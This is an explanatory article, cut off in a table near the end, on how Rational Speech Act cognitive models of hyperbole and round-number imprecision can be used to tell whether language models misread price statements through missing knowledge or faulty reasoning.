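# Using computational cognitive models to find where AI and human language understanding diverge

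## What is the problem, and what is a computational cognitive model?

A friend says, "This coffee cost me a million dollars!" Listeners understand that the coffee was expensive and that the friend is unhappy about the price, but that it was nowhere near a million dollars. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the question of whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, interpret such remarks as people do. If they don't, a computational cognitive model can help researchers find which part of the interpretation goes wrong. Such a model is a theory of a mental ability, written as explicit calculations. It gives numerical predictions of people's judgments and splits the ability into parts that researchers can measure separately in people and in language models.

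The coffee remark suggests what some of the parts must be. To recognize the exaggeration, the listener has to know what "a million dollars" literally means and roughly what coffee costs. The same sentence about a house in an expensive city would be an ordinary report of a price. The listener also has to guess the friend's purpose, since an absurdly high number is useful for complaining but not for filling in an expense claim.

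### Literal and intended meaning

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from the literal meaning of words to what the speaker intends in context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) gives the example of someone who answers a lunch invitation with "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for", which is a refusal even though the words don't mention lunch. In a view of language that goes back to John Locke, the speaker encodes a thought in words and the listener decodes it. Decoding the reply gives the listener only a fact about the speaker's teaching schedule. To recognize the refusal, the listener has to ask why the speaker would mention that fact now. The philosopher Paul Grice built his theory of conversation on this point. In his theory, as Goodman and Frank summarize it in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, listeners assume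 that speakers choose their words for a purpose, and work backward from the words to that purpose.

Two cases of this involve numbers. One is hyperbole, or deliberate exaggeration, such as telling a friend that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars. The statement is false but still informative, because it conveys the speaker's opinion that the kettle was too expensive. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) calls this kind of attitude affect. In *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, hundreds of English speakers picked out the uses of hyperbole, and their top choice was "to clarify". This makes sense because the speaker is clarifying an opinion rather than a price.

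The other case is the pragmatic halo, the tendency to read round numbers as approximate and sharp numbers as exact. A wait of "30 minutes" may have been 28 or 33, while a wait of "32 minutes" was probably 32. The term comes from the linguist Peter Lasersohn. If Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, *Pragmatic Halos* (Lasersohn, 1999) treats "Mary arrived at three o'clock" as literally false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. The halo here is the set of times around three that count as close enough in the situation.

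Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* explains why people often read round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. It starts with a Swiss road sign that announces a stop sign in 103 metres, which strikes visitors as absurdly precise. Krifka's explanation depends on what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant "thirty-eight" roughly could have said "forty", which is shorter, so the listener infers that "thirty-eight" is exact. "Forty" can be exact or approximate, but the approximate reading covers more possible values and is therefore more likely to be correct. Krifka concedes that length does not explain every case. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds more approximate, presumably because people divide hours into quarters.

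The halo is more contested than hyperbole. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, found that people readily accept "30 marbles" as a reasonable description of 33 marbles, and more readily than they accept an equally wrong sharp number. But when asked whether the speaker was *right*, participants accepted a count that was off by three only about 15% of the time, with little difference between round and sharp numbers. These experiments used counted objects and gave no hint of why the number mattered, so they do not settle how people interpret prices in conversation. Still, they are a good reason to state the halo as a comparison between round and sharp numbers, which is how Kao and colleagues measured it. Their participants favored the exact reading less strongly for round prices than for sharp ones, which can be true even if most people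 read most numbers exactly.

Numbers are practical for this kind of research, as Kao and colleagues point out. The literal meaning of "1,000 dollars" is precise and easy to put into an equation, and people's ideas of what things cost are easy to measure. Metaphors are harder to put into an equation, and the beliefs people use to interpret them are harder to measure.

### How to ask a language model for a probability

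A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) gives the example of computing the probability that "fish" follows "Thanks for all the". Developers train the program on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Further training on people's feedback makes it better at answering questions. A user enters text, called the prompt, and the program produces its reply piece by piece. Stanford's *Introduction to Large Language Models* explains that each new piece depends on the prompt and the pieces already generated.

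A language model's "probability" can mean either the number it assigns internally to the next word or a number it writes when someone asks for one. Tsvilodub and colleagues collected the written numbers. In one of their prompts, Daniel has bought an electric kettle and tells a friend, "It cost $47." The prompt then asks for the probability that the kettle cost $50, on a scale from 0 for "impossible" to 1 for "extremely likely". Kao and colleagues had earlier asked people nearly the same question, and they answered with a slider.

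A language model writes probabilities as text, and nothing guarantees that a set of them will obey the laws of probability. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether judgments about related events are consistent, such as whether the chances of an event and of its opposite add up to one. GPT-4, a model from 2023, failed such tests systematically, and people fail them in similar ways. Models and people can still be compared, but these failures are a reason to rescale the answers so that the probabilities of all the possible prices add up to one, as Kao and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues both did.

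### Why not just count right answers?

Most tests of language models compare answers with an answer key and report the share that match. Suppose the key for the coffee remark reads "exaggeration" and a language model answers "literal". The model may lack information about coffee prices, it may have that information but not apply it, or its training text may have contained few people who exaggerate. The answer is marked wrong in each case, and even after a thousand wrong answers, the score doesn't separate failures by cause.

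Choosing the answer key is also difficult. Nobody has an official answer to how likely it is that a kettle cost $50 if the buyer says $47. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 258 psychological experiments that both people and language models can take, points out that many everyday judgments are like this, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. The first recommendation of *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) is to use people's responses as the ground truth when testing whether an AI system is human-like. The recommendation is based partly on a check of existing benchmarks that give each item a single "correct" label. People who answered the same items often disagreed with the labels, and they expressed degrees of confidence that a single label cannot record.

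Human-like answers aren't always right, and nobody wants a language model to copy people's mistakes in arithmetic. But a remark, such as a complaint about coffee, largely means what speakers and listeners take it to mean. The standard for the kettle question is therefore the average of many people's ratings, which might be 0.3 or 0.7 and is seldom a clear yes or no.

To compare two long lists of such ratings, researchers usually use the correlation, *r*. It is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no straight-line relation, and −1 when they fall exactly on a descending one. Its square, *R*², is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. The cognitive model of Kao and colleagues reached *r* = 0.968 against people's interpretations of prices, or an *R*² of about 0.94. Wu and colleagues tested 50 language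 models released up to April 2026, and the best averaged an *R*² of 0.59 on text experiments. In those experiments, the answers of one half of the human participants predict those of the other half with an *R*² of 0.93.

Correlation (*r*) measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether their values agree. If people rate three possible readings at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a language model rates them at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model rates every reading higher than people do and its ratings are only half as far apart.

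### Bayes' rule, knowledge and reasoning

Grice's theory came with maxims such as "be relevant" and "be truthful". Goodman and Frank complain that informal theories of this kind make only directional predictions. They can predict that listeners will suspect exaggeration more at 10,000 dollars than at 50, but not how much more, and the experimental data consist of exactly such amounts. Cognitive models of interpretation get their numbers from probability theory, and in particular from Bayes' rule:

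P(price | words) = P(words | price) × P(price) / P(words)

P(price) is the prior, the probability of that price before anyone has spoken. P(words | price) is the probability that a buyer who paid that price would say those words. The probability of each price after hearing the words is the product of these two, divided by the sum of the products for all possible prices so that the probabilities add up to one.

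An example with invented figures shows how strongly the prior affects interpretation. Suppose 10,000 people have bought a kettle. Ten of them paid $1,000 and the others paid $50. Of the ten who paid $1,000, nine tell a friend "It cost 1,000 dollars." Of the 9,990 who paid $50, one in a hundred says the same thing as an exaggeration, which makes about 100 people. Only nine of the roughly 109 people who say the sentence mean it literally, so a listener should give the literal reading a probability of about 8%. Now suppose the item is a laptop, and half the buyers paid $1,000 and half paid $500. With the same habits of speech, the probability of the literal reading rises to 99%. People showed this pattern in the experiments of Kao and colleagues, where the less likely a price was for an item beforehand, the more often participants took it as hyperbole.

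Three listeners could misinterpret the sentence about the kettle for different reasons. The first believes that half of all kettles cost $1,000, applies Bayes' rule correctly, and ends up 99% sure that the speaker means it literally. The second knows that only one in a thousand kettles costs that much, but ignores this prior and considers only how well the words fit each price, and so also ends up 99% sure. The third thinks that nobody ever exaggerates, and is certain that the speaker means it literally. The first two listeners' interpretations are identical, but asking them beforehand what kettles cost would reveal the difference.

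The method depends on this distinction between knowledge and reasoning. *Knowledge* is what someone believes before the utterance, such as what kettles cost, how likely a buyer is to find a given price too high, and how people talk about prices. *Reasoning* is how the listener combines those beliefs with the utterance. The first listener lacks knowledge and the second reasons badly. The third has a false belief about speakers, which also counts as a fault of knowledge. This case is borderline because Kao and colleagues did not survey people about what speakers would say. Their cognitive model calculates it from the speaker's possible goals, which involves some reasoning. But one can still treat beliefs about speakers as a separate part of the model, because one can ask people about them without giving them an utterance to interpret.

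A language model's "knowledge" here means the answers it gives to questions about prices, attitudes and speakers before anyone in the story has made the remark. This use of the word leaves open whether a program can believe anything.

### What kind of explanation is this?

Bayes' rule determines which conclusion follows from which beliefs, but not how a brain or a computer reaches it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, which Ku and colleagues apply to language models. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how these are physically realised. Ku and colleagues compare the levels to bird flight. All birds face the same aerodynamic problem, different species solve it with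 different patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles and feathers do the physical work. For a language model, the problem is predicting the next word, the algorithms are whatever procedures it has learned in training, and the implementation is the artificial neurons and connection weights that carry them out.

We can explain a surprising amount at the top level, without looking inside the system. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder, but 30 is more common in text, and a system trained to predict text should do better on common answers. A similar effect could also occur in experiments in which language models read and write prices and probabilities.

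Kao and colleagues describe their theory as a "computational-level hypothesis", which puts it at the first of Marr's levels. Its close fit to people's ratings does not show that listeners multiply probabilities in their heads. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the ideal show what needs to be explained at the lower levels. Similarly, finding faulty reasoning in a language model means finding that its interpretations do not follow from its own answers about prices and speakers. Identifying the internal process that produced the mismatch requires analysis at the other two levels.

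## How does a cognitive model work out what a speaker means by a number?

Bayes' rule requires a prior for each price and the probability that a buyer who paid it would say those words. Surveys can supply the priors. The probability of the words is harder to measure, because what buyers say depends on what else they could have said and on why they are talking about the price. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, calculates this probability instead. It assumes that speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and that listeners know this.

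### The basic model

Suppose a speaker and a listener are looking at a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) uses this game to explain the model's three layers.

The bottom layer is an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who believes whatever the speaker says and thinks no further:

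L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m)

Here u is the utterance and m is a meaning the speaker might have in mind, in this case one of the objects. ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the utterance is literally true of m and 0 if it is false. P(m) is the prior probability of m. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be rescaled to add up to one across all meanings. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who hears "blue" assigns each blue object a probability of 1/2, and one who hears "circle" assigns the only circle a probability of 1.

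The speaker, S₁, predicts this listener's reaction and weighs it against the effort of speaking:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

The term log L₀(m | u) measures how informative the utterance is. It is 0 if the literal listener would be certain of the right meaning, and it becomes more negative as the listener's probability for that meaning falls. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which might reflect its length or the rarity of its words. The exponential function, exp, turns the difference between the two into a positive number, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the best option. When α is very high, the speaker nearly always picks that option. With α = 1 and equal costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker uses each word in proportion to its chance of getting the meaning across. For the blue circle, that chance is 1 for "circle" and 1/2 for "blue",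 so the speaker says "circle" two times out of three. For the blue square, the chance is 1/2 for both "blue" and "square", so the speaker says each half the time.

The top layer is the pragmatic listener, L₁, who hears the word and uses Bayes' rule to work backward to the meaning:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" with probability 1/2, and one who means the blue circle says it with probability 1/3. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener therefore gives the square a probability of 60% and the circle 40%. The word is equally true of both, but a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

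In experiments with such games, participants bet money on which object the speaker meant, and Goodman and Frank report that the model closely matched the average bets. The model could add more layers, starting with a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener. The evidence that people reason that far is mixed, and one experiment Goodman and Frank review found signs of it in about 15% of participants.

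### Why the basic model takes every exaggeration literally

The same steps apply when the speaker is describing a price instead of an object. Suppose a kettle cost 50, 500 or 10,000 dollars, and the buyer says "10,000". The sentence is literally true of only one price, so the literal listener gives 50 dollars a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the informativeness of "10,000" is minus infinity for a buyer who paid 50 dollars, and S₁ gives it a probability of zero. The pragmatic listener multiplies the prior for 50 dollars by that zero, which rules out 50 dollars even though nearly all kettles cost about that much. The same happens to 500 dollars, so after rescaling, 10,000 dollars has a probability of 100%.

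Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)^2* that the basic model gives zero probability to every meaning that makes the utterance false, for any prior and any α above zero. In their example, someone says during a blizzard that the weather is amazing, and the basic listener concludes that it is.

The problem is that the model treats truthfulness as an absolute rule, which people complaining about a coffee don't always follow. Scontras and colleagues show that, with equal priors, the speaker's formula is a product of three factors, which correspond to Grice's maxims about being truthful, informative and brief. The speaker can trade informativeness against brevity, and α controls how much both matter. But the truth factor is either 0 or 1, and 0 raised to any positive power is still 0, so the speaker never says anything false. Letting speakers say false things by accident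 would remove the zeros, but it wouldn't explain why annoyed buyers choose numbers that are too high.

### Adding attitudes and goals

Kao and colleagues kept the three layers and changed what the speaker is trying to convey. A meaning now has two parts, the price s (for "state of the world") and the affect a, which is 1 if the buyer finds the item too expensive and 0 if not. The words "10,000 dollars" don't mention affect. But people know that someone who pays that much for a kettle probably finds it too expensive, so a literal listener who believes the price will also infer the attitude:

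L₀(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if s = u, and 0 otherwise

P(a | s) is the affect prior, the probability that a buyer who paid s has attitude a. The price prior drops out because the literal listener assumes the stated price is true.

Affect alone does not solve the problem. A speaker who wants to convey both the price and the attitude correctly still can't state a false price. Kao and colleagues therefore gave the speaker a communicative goal, g, which picks out the part of the meaning that the speaker cares about conveying. The goal can be the price, the attitude, or both, and a speaker who cares about the price may want to convey it exactly or only to the nearest ten dollars. That makes five different goals. The speaker's formula becomes:

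S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ e^(−C(u)) × Σ δ[g(s′, a′) = g(s, a)] × L₀(s′, a′ | u)

The sum, Σ, runs over every possible combination of a price s′ and an attitude a′. The symbol δ is 1 when the combination matches the speaker's real meaning on the part they want to convey, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the probability that the literal listener gets that part right, whatever else the listener gets wrong. The factor e^(−C(u)) makes utterances that take more effort less likely, and α is missing because Kao and colleagues in effect set it to 1. If a buyer wants to convey only that the kettle was too expensive, "10,000" works well because the literal listener will infer the right attitude, even though they will get the price wrong.

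The pragmatic listener doesn't know which goal the speaker has, and so considers all of them:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g)

This time the sum runs over the goals. P(s) is the price prior and P(g) is the prior probability of each goal. Kao and colleagues measured P(s) and P(a | s) by asking people, but assumed that all goals were equally likely. Linguists call the topic a remark addresses the "question under discussion", and in those terms the listener works out the question and the answer at the same time.

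### Working through "It cost 10,000 dollars"

A small version with invented figures shows how these equations produce a nonliteral reading. The kettle has three possible prices:

| Price | Prior probability | Chance that the buyer finds it too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.900 | 0.1 |
| $500 | 0.099 | 0.8 |
| $10,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

The buyer wants to convey either the exact price or the attitude, each with probability 0.5. All three numbers take the same effort to say, so effort cancels out.

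The **literal listener** takes the number as the true price and infers the buyer's attitude from it. The probability that the buyer finds the kettle too expensive is 0.1 after "50", 0.8 after "500" and 1.0 after "10,000".

**Speaker.** Buyers who want to convey the price always state the true one, so they say "10,000" only if they paid it. Buyers who want to convey that the kettle was too expensive choose among the numbers in proportion to 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0. They say "10,000" with probability 1.0 / (0.1 + 0.8 + 1.0) = 0.526, whatever the kettle cost. Buyers who want to convey that the price was fine never say "10,000", because the literal listener would be certain that the kettle was too expensive.

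**Pragmatic listener.** For each price, the listener multiplies the prior probability of an annoyed buyer by the probability that such a buyer says "10,000", averaged over the two goals:

| Price | Paid it and finds it too expensive | Says "10,000" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.900 × 0.1 = 0.0900 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.526 = 0.263 | 0.02368 | 52% |
| $500 | 0.099 × 0.8 = 0.0792 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.526 = 0.263 | 0.02084 | 46% |
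| $10,000 | 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.0010 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.526 = 0.763 | 0.00076 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.04529, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Satisfied buyers contribute nothing to the total, because those who paid 50 or 500 dollars never say "10,000", and in this example no buyer who paid 10,000 is satisfied. The listener is therefore certain that the buyer finds the kettle too expensive, although the probability of that was only 17% before the buyer spoke.

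The listener also becomes about 99% sure that the buyer's goal was to convey an attitude. The remark therefore means almost the same as "It was too expensive". If the buyer had said that instead, and the listener had believed it, the listener would have given the three prices probabilities of about 53%, 47% and 1%. The listener still learns something about the price from the exaggeration, since the probability of 500 dollars rises from about 10% to 46%.

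The same equations produce a literal reading when the price is ordinary. After hearing "50", the listener is 99% sure that the kettle cost 50 dollars, and the probability that the buyer finds it too expensive falls from 17% to 6%.

The model's results for "500" are less realistic. Buyers who want to convey that the price was fine choose between "50" and "500" in proportion to 0.9 and 0.2, so they say "500" 18% of the time. As a result, the listener's most probable interpretation of "500", at 46%, is a satisfied buyer who paid 50 dollars, though real people don't talk that way. This happens because α = 1 gives the speaker only a loose preference for the better option. With α = 4, the probability of this interpretation drops to about 1%.

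### Where the pragmatic halo comes from

The model explains the pragmatic halo by assuming that speakers sometimes want to convey only a rough price, and that sharp numbers carry a larger penalty than round ones. Suppose a kettle costs 50 or 51 dollars with equal probability, and the buyer is equally likely to want to convey the exact price or a rough one. If the buyer wants to convey a rough price, "50" and "51" are equally informative, so only the penalty affects the choice. Kao and colleagues settled on a penalty of 1 for round numbers and 3.4 for sharp ones. The difference of 2.4 makes a buyer who wants to convey a rough price e^2.4, or about 11, times as likely to say "50" as "51".

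On hearing "51", the listener is then 93% sure that the kettle cost exactly 51 dollars, for the reason Krifka gave for "thirty-eight". On hearing "50", the listener is only 68% sure that it cost exactly 50 dollars, since many buyers who paid 51 would say "50" too. If both numbers took equal effort to say, the listener would be 75% sure of the exact price in either case, and the difference between round and sharp numbers would disappear.

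### Testing the model on people

Kao and colleagues tested the model with electric kettles, watches and laptops, which people expect to have quite different prices. They recruited all their participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty people rated how likely someone was to buy each item at each of ten prices, from about 50 to about 10,000 dollars. Another thirty read that someone had paid a given price and rated how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive. In neither survey did the buyer say anything. The web textbook chapter *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion* lists the averages for the kettle, and adding together each round price and its sharp neighbor gives these figures:

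| Kettle price | Price prior | Chance that the buyer finds it too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| $50 or $51 | 80.7% | 32% |
| $500 or $501 | 10.7% | 79% |
| $1,000 or $1,001 | 4.3% | 89% |
| $5,000 or $5,001 | 2.2% | 95% |
| $10,000 or $10,001 | 2.0% | 99% |

Presumably no one expects one kettle in fifty to cost about 10,000 dollars. People gave these ratings with a slider, and moving it slightly away from "impossible" is enough to produce such a figure. The priors are better read as a record of how people use the slider than as estimates of kettle prices.

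In the main experiment, 120 participants each read 15 short scenes in which a friend asks whether an item was expensive and the buyer answers "It cost *u* dollars", with a different number each time. They rated how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive, and then how likely each of ten prices was to be the real one. Kao and colleagues rescaled the price ratings and averaged them for each of 300 combinations of an item, a stated price and a possible real price. The model's predictions correlated with these averages at *r* = 0.968.

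In a further experiment, 160 participants learned both the real price and what the buyer said, such as a buyer who paid 50 dollars and said "500", and rated how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive. For the same real price, people attributed more annoyance to buyers who exaggerated than to those who told the truth. The model predicts this because exaggerating is a sign of annoyance. In the small example above, the model gives a 6% chance that a buyer who paid 50 dollars and says so finds the kettle too expensive, and a 100% chance if the buyer says "10,000" instead.

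The correlation for attitudes was lower, at *r* = 0.775 across 45 combinations, but people's answers were also noisier. The split-half reliability, which measures how well one half of the participants predicts the other half, was 0.833. Kao and colleagues conclude that the model captures most of the reliable variation. That seems fair, though the comparison probably makes the model look slightly better than it is. They compared the model with the average over all participants, which is less noisy than an average over half of them, so a perfect model should score above 0.833. However, they had chosen the model's adjustable settings to fit the price ratings, not the attitude ratings tested here.

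### What happens when a part is missing

A model with this many parts might fit well even if some of them did no work. Kao and colleagues checked this by simplifying one part at a time and comparing the resulting pattern with people's answers:

| Simplified version | What it no longer predicts |
|---|---|
| The speaker always wants to convey the exact price | Any nonliteral reading |
| The goal is an exact or a rough price, never an attitude | Hyperbole: a kettle for "1,000" cost 1,000 or 1,001 dollars |
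| The goal is an exact price or an attitude, never a rough price | The approximate reading of round numbers |
| All prices are equally likely beforehand | The differences in hyperbole between kettles, watches and laptops |
| Annoyance is equally likely at every price | The extra annoyance that people hear in an exaggeration |
| Round and sharp numbers cost the same | The difference between round and sharp numbers |

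The version without alternative goals still had the affect prior, which included the information that a buyer who pays 1,000 dollars for a kettle is probably annoyed, but it interpreted the price completely literally. Facts about prices and attitudes therefore aren't enough for a nonliteral reading. The listener also has to consider that the speaker may not be trying to report the price.

The flat priors fail for a different reason. If every price is equally likely, "10,000" is as plausible for a kettle as for a laptop. If annoyance is equally likely at every price, a high number carries no information about the buyer's attitude, so a buyer who wants to show annoyance has no reason to exaggerate.

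### The two settings fitted to the data

Most of the model's inputs came from the surveys or from assumptions that Kao and colleagues made in advance. They chose two numbers to match people's answers. One is the cost ratio, C, which sets how much more effort it takes to say a sharp number than a round one. The other, λ, converts the model's probabilities into predicted slider ratings, because people tend to avoid the ends of a slider.

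The paper mistakenly says that Kao and colleagues "multiplied" each probability by λ and then rescaled the results to add up to one. Rescaling would undo the multiplication, so probabilities of 52%, 46% and 2% would stay the same for any positive λ. But the paper also calls the step a power-law transformation, which means raising each probability to the power λ. Franke (2018) writes λ as an exponent in *Non-literal interpretation of number words*, a set of lecture slides about the model, and gives it the same value as the paper, 0.25. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeat the word "multiplied", but when they refitted the model to the same human data, they found a best value of 0.44. If λ were a multiplier, there would be no best value, because every positive value would fit equally well.

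The exponent λ changes the predictions substantially. Raising the results of the kettle example to the power 0.25 and rescaling turns 52%, 46% and 2% into about 42%, 41% and 18%, where the last figure is the literal reading. The order stays the same and zeros stay zero. The high correlation for prices is therefore with heavily flattened predictions. Kao and colleagues attribute the flattening to the way people use sliders. People may also be less certain of their interpretations than the model's unflattened predictions imply, and the value of λ can't distinguish between these explanations.

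The cost ratio has little influence on the overall fit. Kao and colleagues first chose λ and the cost ratio C to maximize the correlation, which gave λ = 0.36, C = 1.3 and *r* = 0.974. Any ratio from 1.1 to 3.7 did nearly as well. They then chose the values within that range that best reproduced the size of the halo, λ = 0.25 and C = 3.4, which gave the published *r* of 0.968. Since such different cost ratios give almost the same correlation, the correlation is very weak evidence that the model gets the halo right. The direct comparison of round and sharp numbers, where the version with equal costs failed, is better evidence.

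### Is affect the right explanation?

The same approach works for other kinds of nonliteral language if the model represents different parts of meaning. Scontras and colleagues describe a model of irony in which a speaker who calls a sunny day "terrible" may be conveying how strongly they feel about the weather, and a model of metaphor in which "John is a whale" conveys something about John's size. RSA models of polite speech add the speaker's goal of being kind. But for each extension, a researcher must decide in advance what speakers might want to convey, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object that these motives are often hard to determine.

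Their alternative leaves out attitudes. Its pragmatic listener considers four ways of talking about a price (literal, exaggerated, understated and rounded) and treats them as equally likely. On the 2014 price ratings, its predictions were off by 0.0467 on average, compared with 0.0436 for the model of Kao and colleagues. The difference is small, so the price ratings alone are weak evidence that people interpret exaggerations by reasoning about affect.

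The attitude ratings are better evidence, because the alternative model makes no prediction about them. That model also has the concept of exaggeration built in. It defines hyperbole as a stated price more than 10 dollars above the real one, whereas Kao and colleagues derive hyperbole from what speakers want to convey. This makes the alternative model less useful for finding the source of a misinterpretation. Measuring its inputs would require asking how likely a remark is to be an exaggeration, which is already a large part of interpreting it. The priors in the model of Kao and colleagues avoid this problem, because a person or a language model can state them before hearing the remark.

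## How can a test tell missing knowledge from faulty reasoning?

In the small kettle example, a listener with accurate priors who considers the speaker's possible goals gives the literal reading of "It cost 10,000 dollars" a probability of only 2%. At least three faults would each make this listener far too literal.

If the listener has no idea what kettles cost and considers 50, 500 and 10,000 dollars equally likely, the priors cancel out. The probability of each price is then proportional to the chance that a buyer who paid it is annoyed, multiplied by the chance that such a buyer says "10,000". That gives 0.1 × 0.263 = 0.03 for 50 dollars, 0.8 × 0.263 = 0.21 for 500 dollars, and 1.0 × 0.763 = 0.76 for 10,000 dollars. These add up to one, so the literal reading now has a probability of 76%.

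If the listener has the correct priors again but no longer infers the buyer's goals, it assumes, as in the basic RSA model, that every buyer is reporting the exact price. The literal reading then has a probability of 100%.

A listener can also have the correct priors and consider both goals but be wrong about how people talk. In the original example, 53% of the buyers who want to convey that the kettle was too expensive say "10,000". If the listener believes that only 0.19% of them do, it gives the literal reading a probability of 76%, the same as the listener who knows nothing about prices.

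If the only question is what the speaker meant, all three listeners will seem "too literal". The full set of answers gives some clues to the cause. The listener with no idea of prices puts most of the remaining 24% on 500 dollars, while the one who thinks exaggeration is rare splits it almost evenly between 50 and 500. But real answers are noisy, and a listener can have several faults at once, so it's easier to ask the listener what kettles cost.

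### The same problem in people

Psychologists face this problem when people misunderstand each other. In *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, Trott and Bergen (2018) had 42 people read short stories that ended in an ambiguous remark. In one story, a character says that it's cold in the car, which could be a request to turn on the heater or just a complaint. The reader knows that the heater is broken, but the speaker can be expected to know this in only one version of the story. In that version, the remark is probably just a complaint.

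Readers interpreted the remark as a request 76% of the time when the speaker didn't know about the obstacle and 30% when the speaker did. But about a fifth of the readers showed no difference between the versions, or a difference in the opposite direction. Perhaps they never worked out what the speaker knew, or perhaps they did but didn't use it to interpret the remark. Trott and Bergen call working out what the speaker knows "sampling" information about mental states, and using it "deploying" that information.

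Their experiments also show how easily a question can mix the two. In the first version of the question, the literal answer option mentioned the obstacle. For example, the option for a remark about getting to a party began "Since your car is in the shop". Readers could therefore pick an option by remembering what the speaker knew, without interpreting the remark. When new participants only had to say whether the speaker was making a request, the gap between the two versions of the stories shrank from 46 percentage points to 15.

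Trott and Bergen (2020), in *When Do Comprehenders Mentalize for Pragmatic Inference?*, separated the steps by varying the task. Some tasks asked participants to report what a character knew. Others gave them that information and asked them only to interpret a remark. Participants' skill at reasoning about other minds correlated with their performance on both. The correlation was weak or absent when they had to interpret the remark using only implicit clues about what the character knew. Trott and Bergen conclude that people use this skill flexibly, depending on the task. Success at stating what a speaker knows therefore doesn't reliably predict whether someone will use that knowledge to interpret the speaker's words.

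The psychologist Ian Apperly makes a similar distinction between inferring another person's perspective, storing it and using it. In a laboratory task he discusses, a "director" asks a participant to pick out objects, some of which the director can't see. Participants can tell which objects are hidden from the director, but still often choose one of them. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites Apperly's work and that of Trott and Bergen as precedents for its own test of language models.

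This apparent failure to use knowledge may instead be a reasonable inference from a wrong belief about how the director talks. Participants may expect a director who knows that some objects are out of sight to describe the intended one with extra care. If the description then fits a hidden object best, it is reasonable to choose that object. The listener who thinks exaggeration is rare makes the same kind of mistake about the kettle.

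### The procedure

Tsvilodub and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. They can go a step further than the psychological experiments above because the RSA model specifies how the parts should combine. It can therefore calculate which interpretation a given set of beliefs ought to produce. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the language model for each component in a separate question. A component is one separately measurable part of the cognitive model: a prior, an utterance likelihood or the final interpretation. The utterance likelihood is the probability that a speaker with a given meaning and goal would say a given sentence.
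2. Compare each component with human data, where such data exist.
3. Run the cognitive model on the language model's own components. This combination is called an LM-RSA.
4. Compare the output of the LM-RSA with people's interpretations, and then with the interpretations that the language model gives when asked directly.

The questions in step 1 are zero-shot prompts, meaning they contain no worked examples. Those for the priors and the interpretation closely follow the questions Kao and colleagues asked people. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

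The questions about utterance likelihoods are more unusual. In one, Bob has bought a laptop for 100 dollars. He thinks it is too expensive and wants to convey both that opinion and the precise price. How likely is he to say that it cost 1,000 dollars? According to the cognitive model, the probability is zero, because a false price wouldn't tell the listener what he actually paid.

Step 3 is needed even if step 2 finds that the language model's priors correlate almost perfectly with people's, because those priors can still distort interpretation. Suppose the true price priors for the kettle are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, as before, and a language model gives 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The two lists correlate at more than 0.999, but the language model's probability for a 10,000-dollar kettle is twenty times too high. With these priors, the RSA model gives the literal reading of "10,000" a probability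 of 26% instead of 2%. Correlation is mostly sensitive to the large probabilities, while hyperbole depends on a very small one. Running the cognitive model on the language model's priors shows how much such errors affect interpretation.

An LM-RSA comes in two versions. The basic one takes only the priors from the language model and calculates what speakers would say from the RSA equations. The full one takes the utterance likelihoods from the language model as well. The three faulty listeners show why both are useful. In this table, each figure is the probability of the literal reading of "10,000", and the listener who ignores goals is assumed to answer correctly when a question states the speaker's goal:

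| Listener's fault | Direct answer | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea what kettles cost | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Ignores the speaker's goals | 100% | 2% | 2% |
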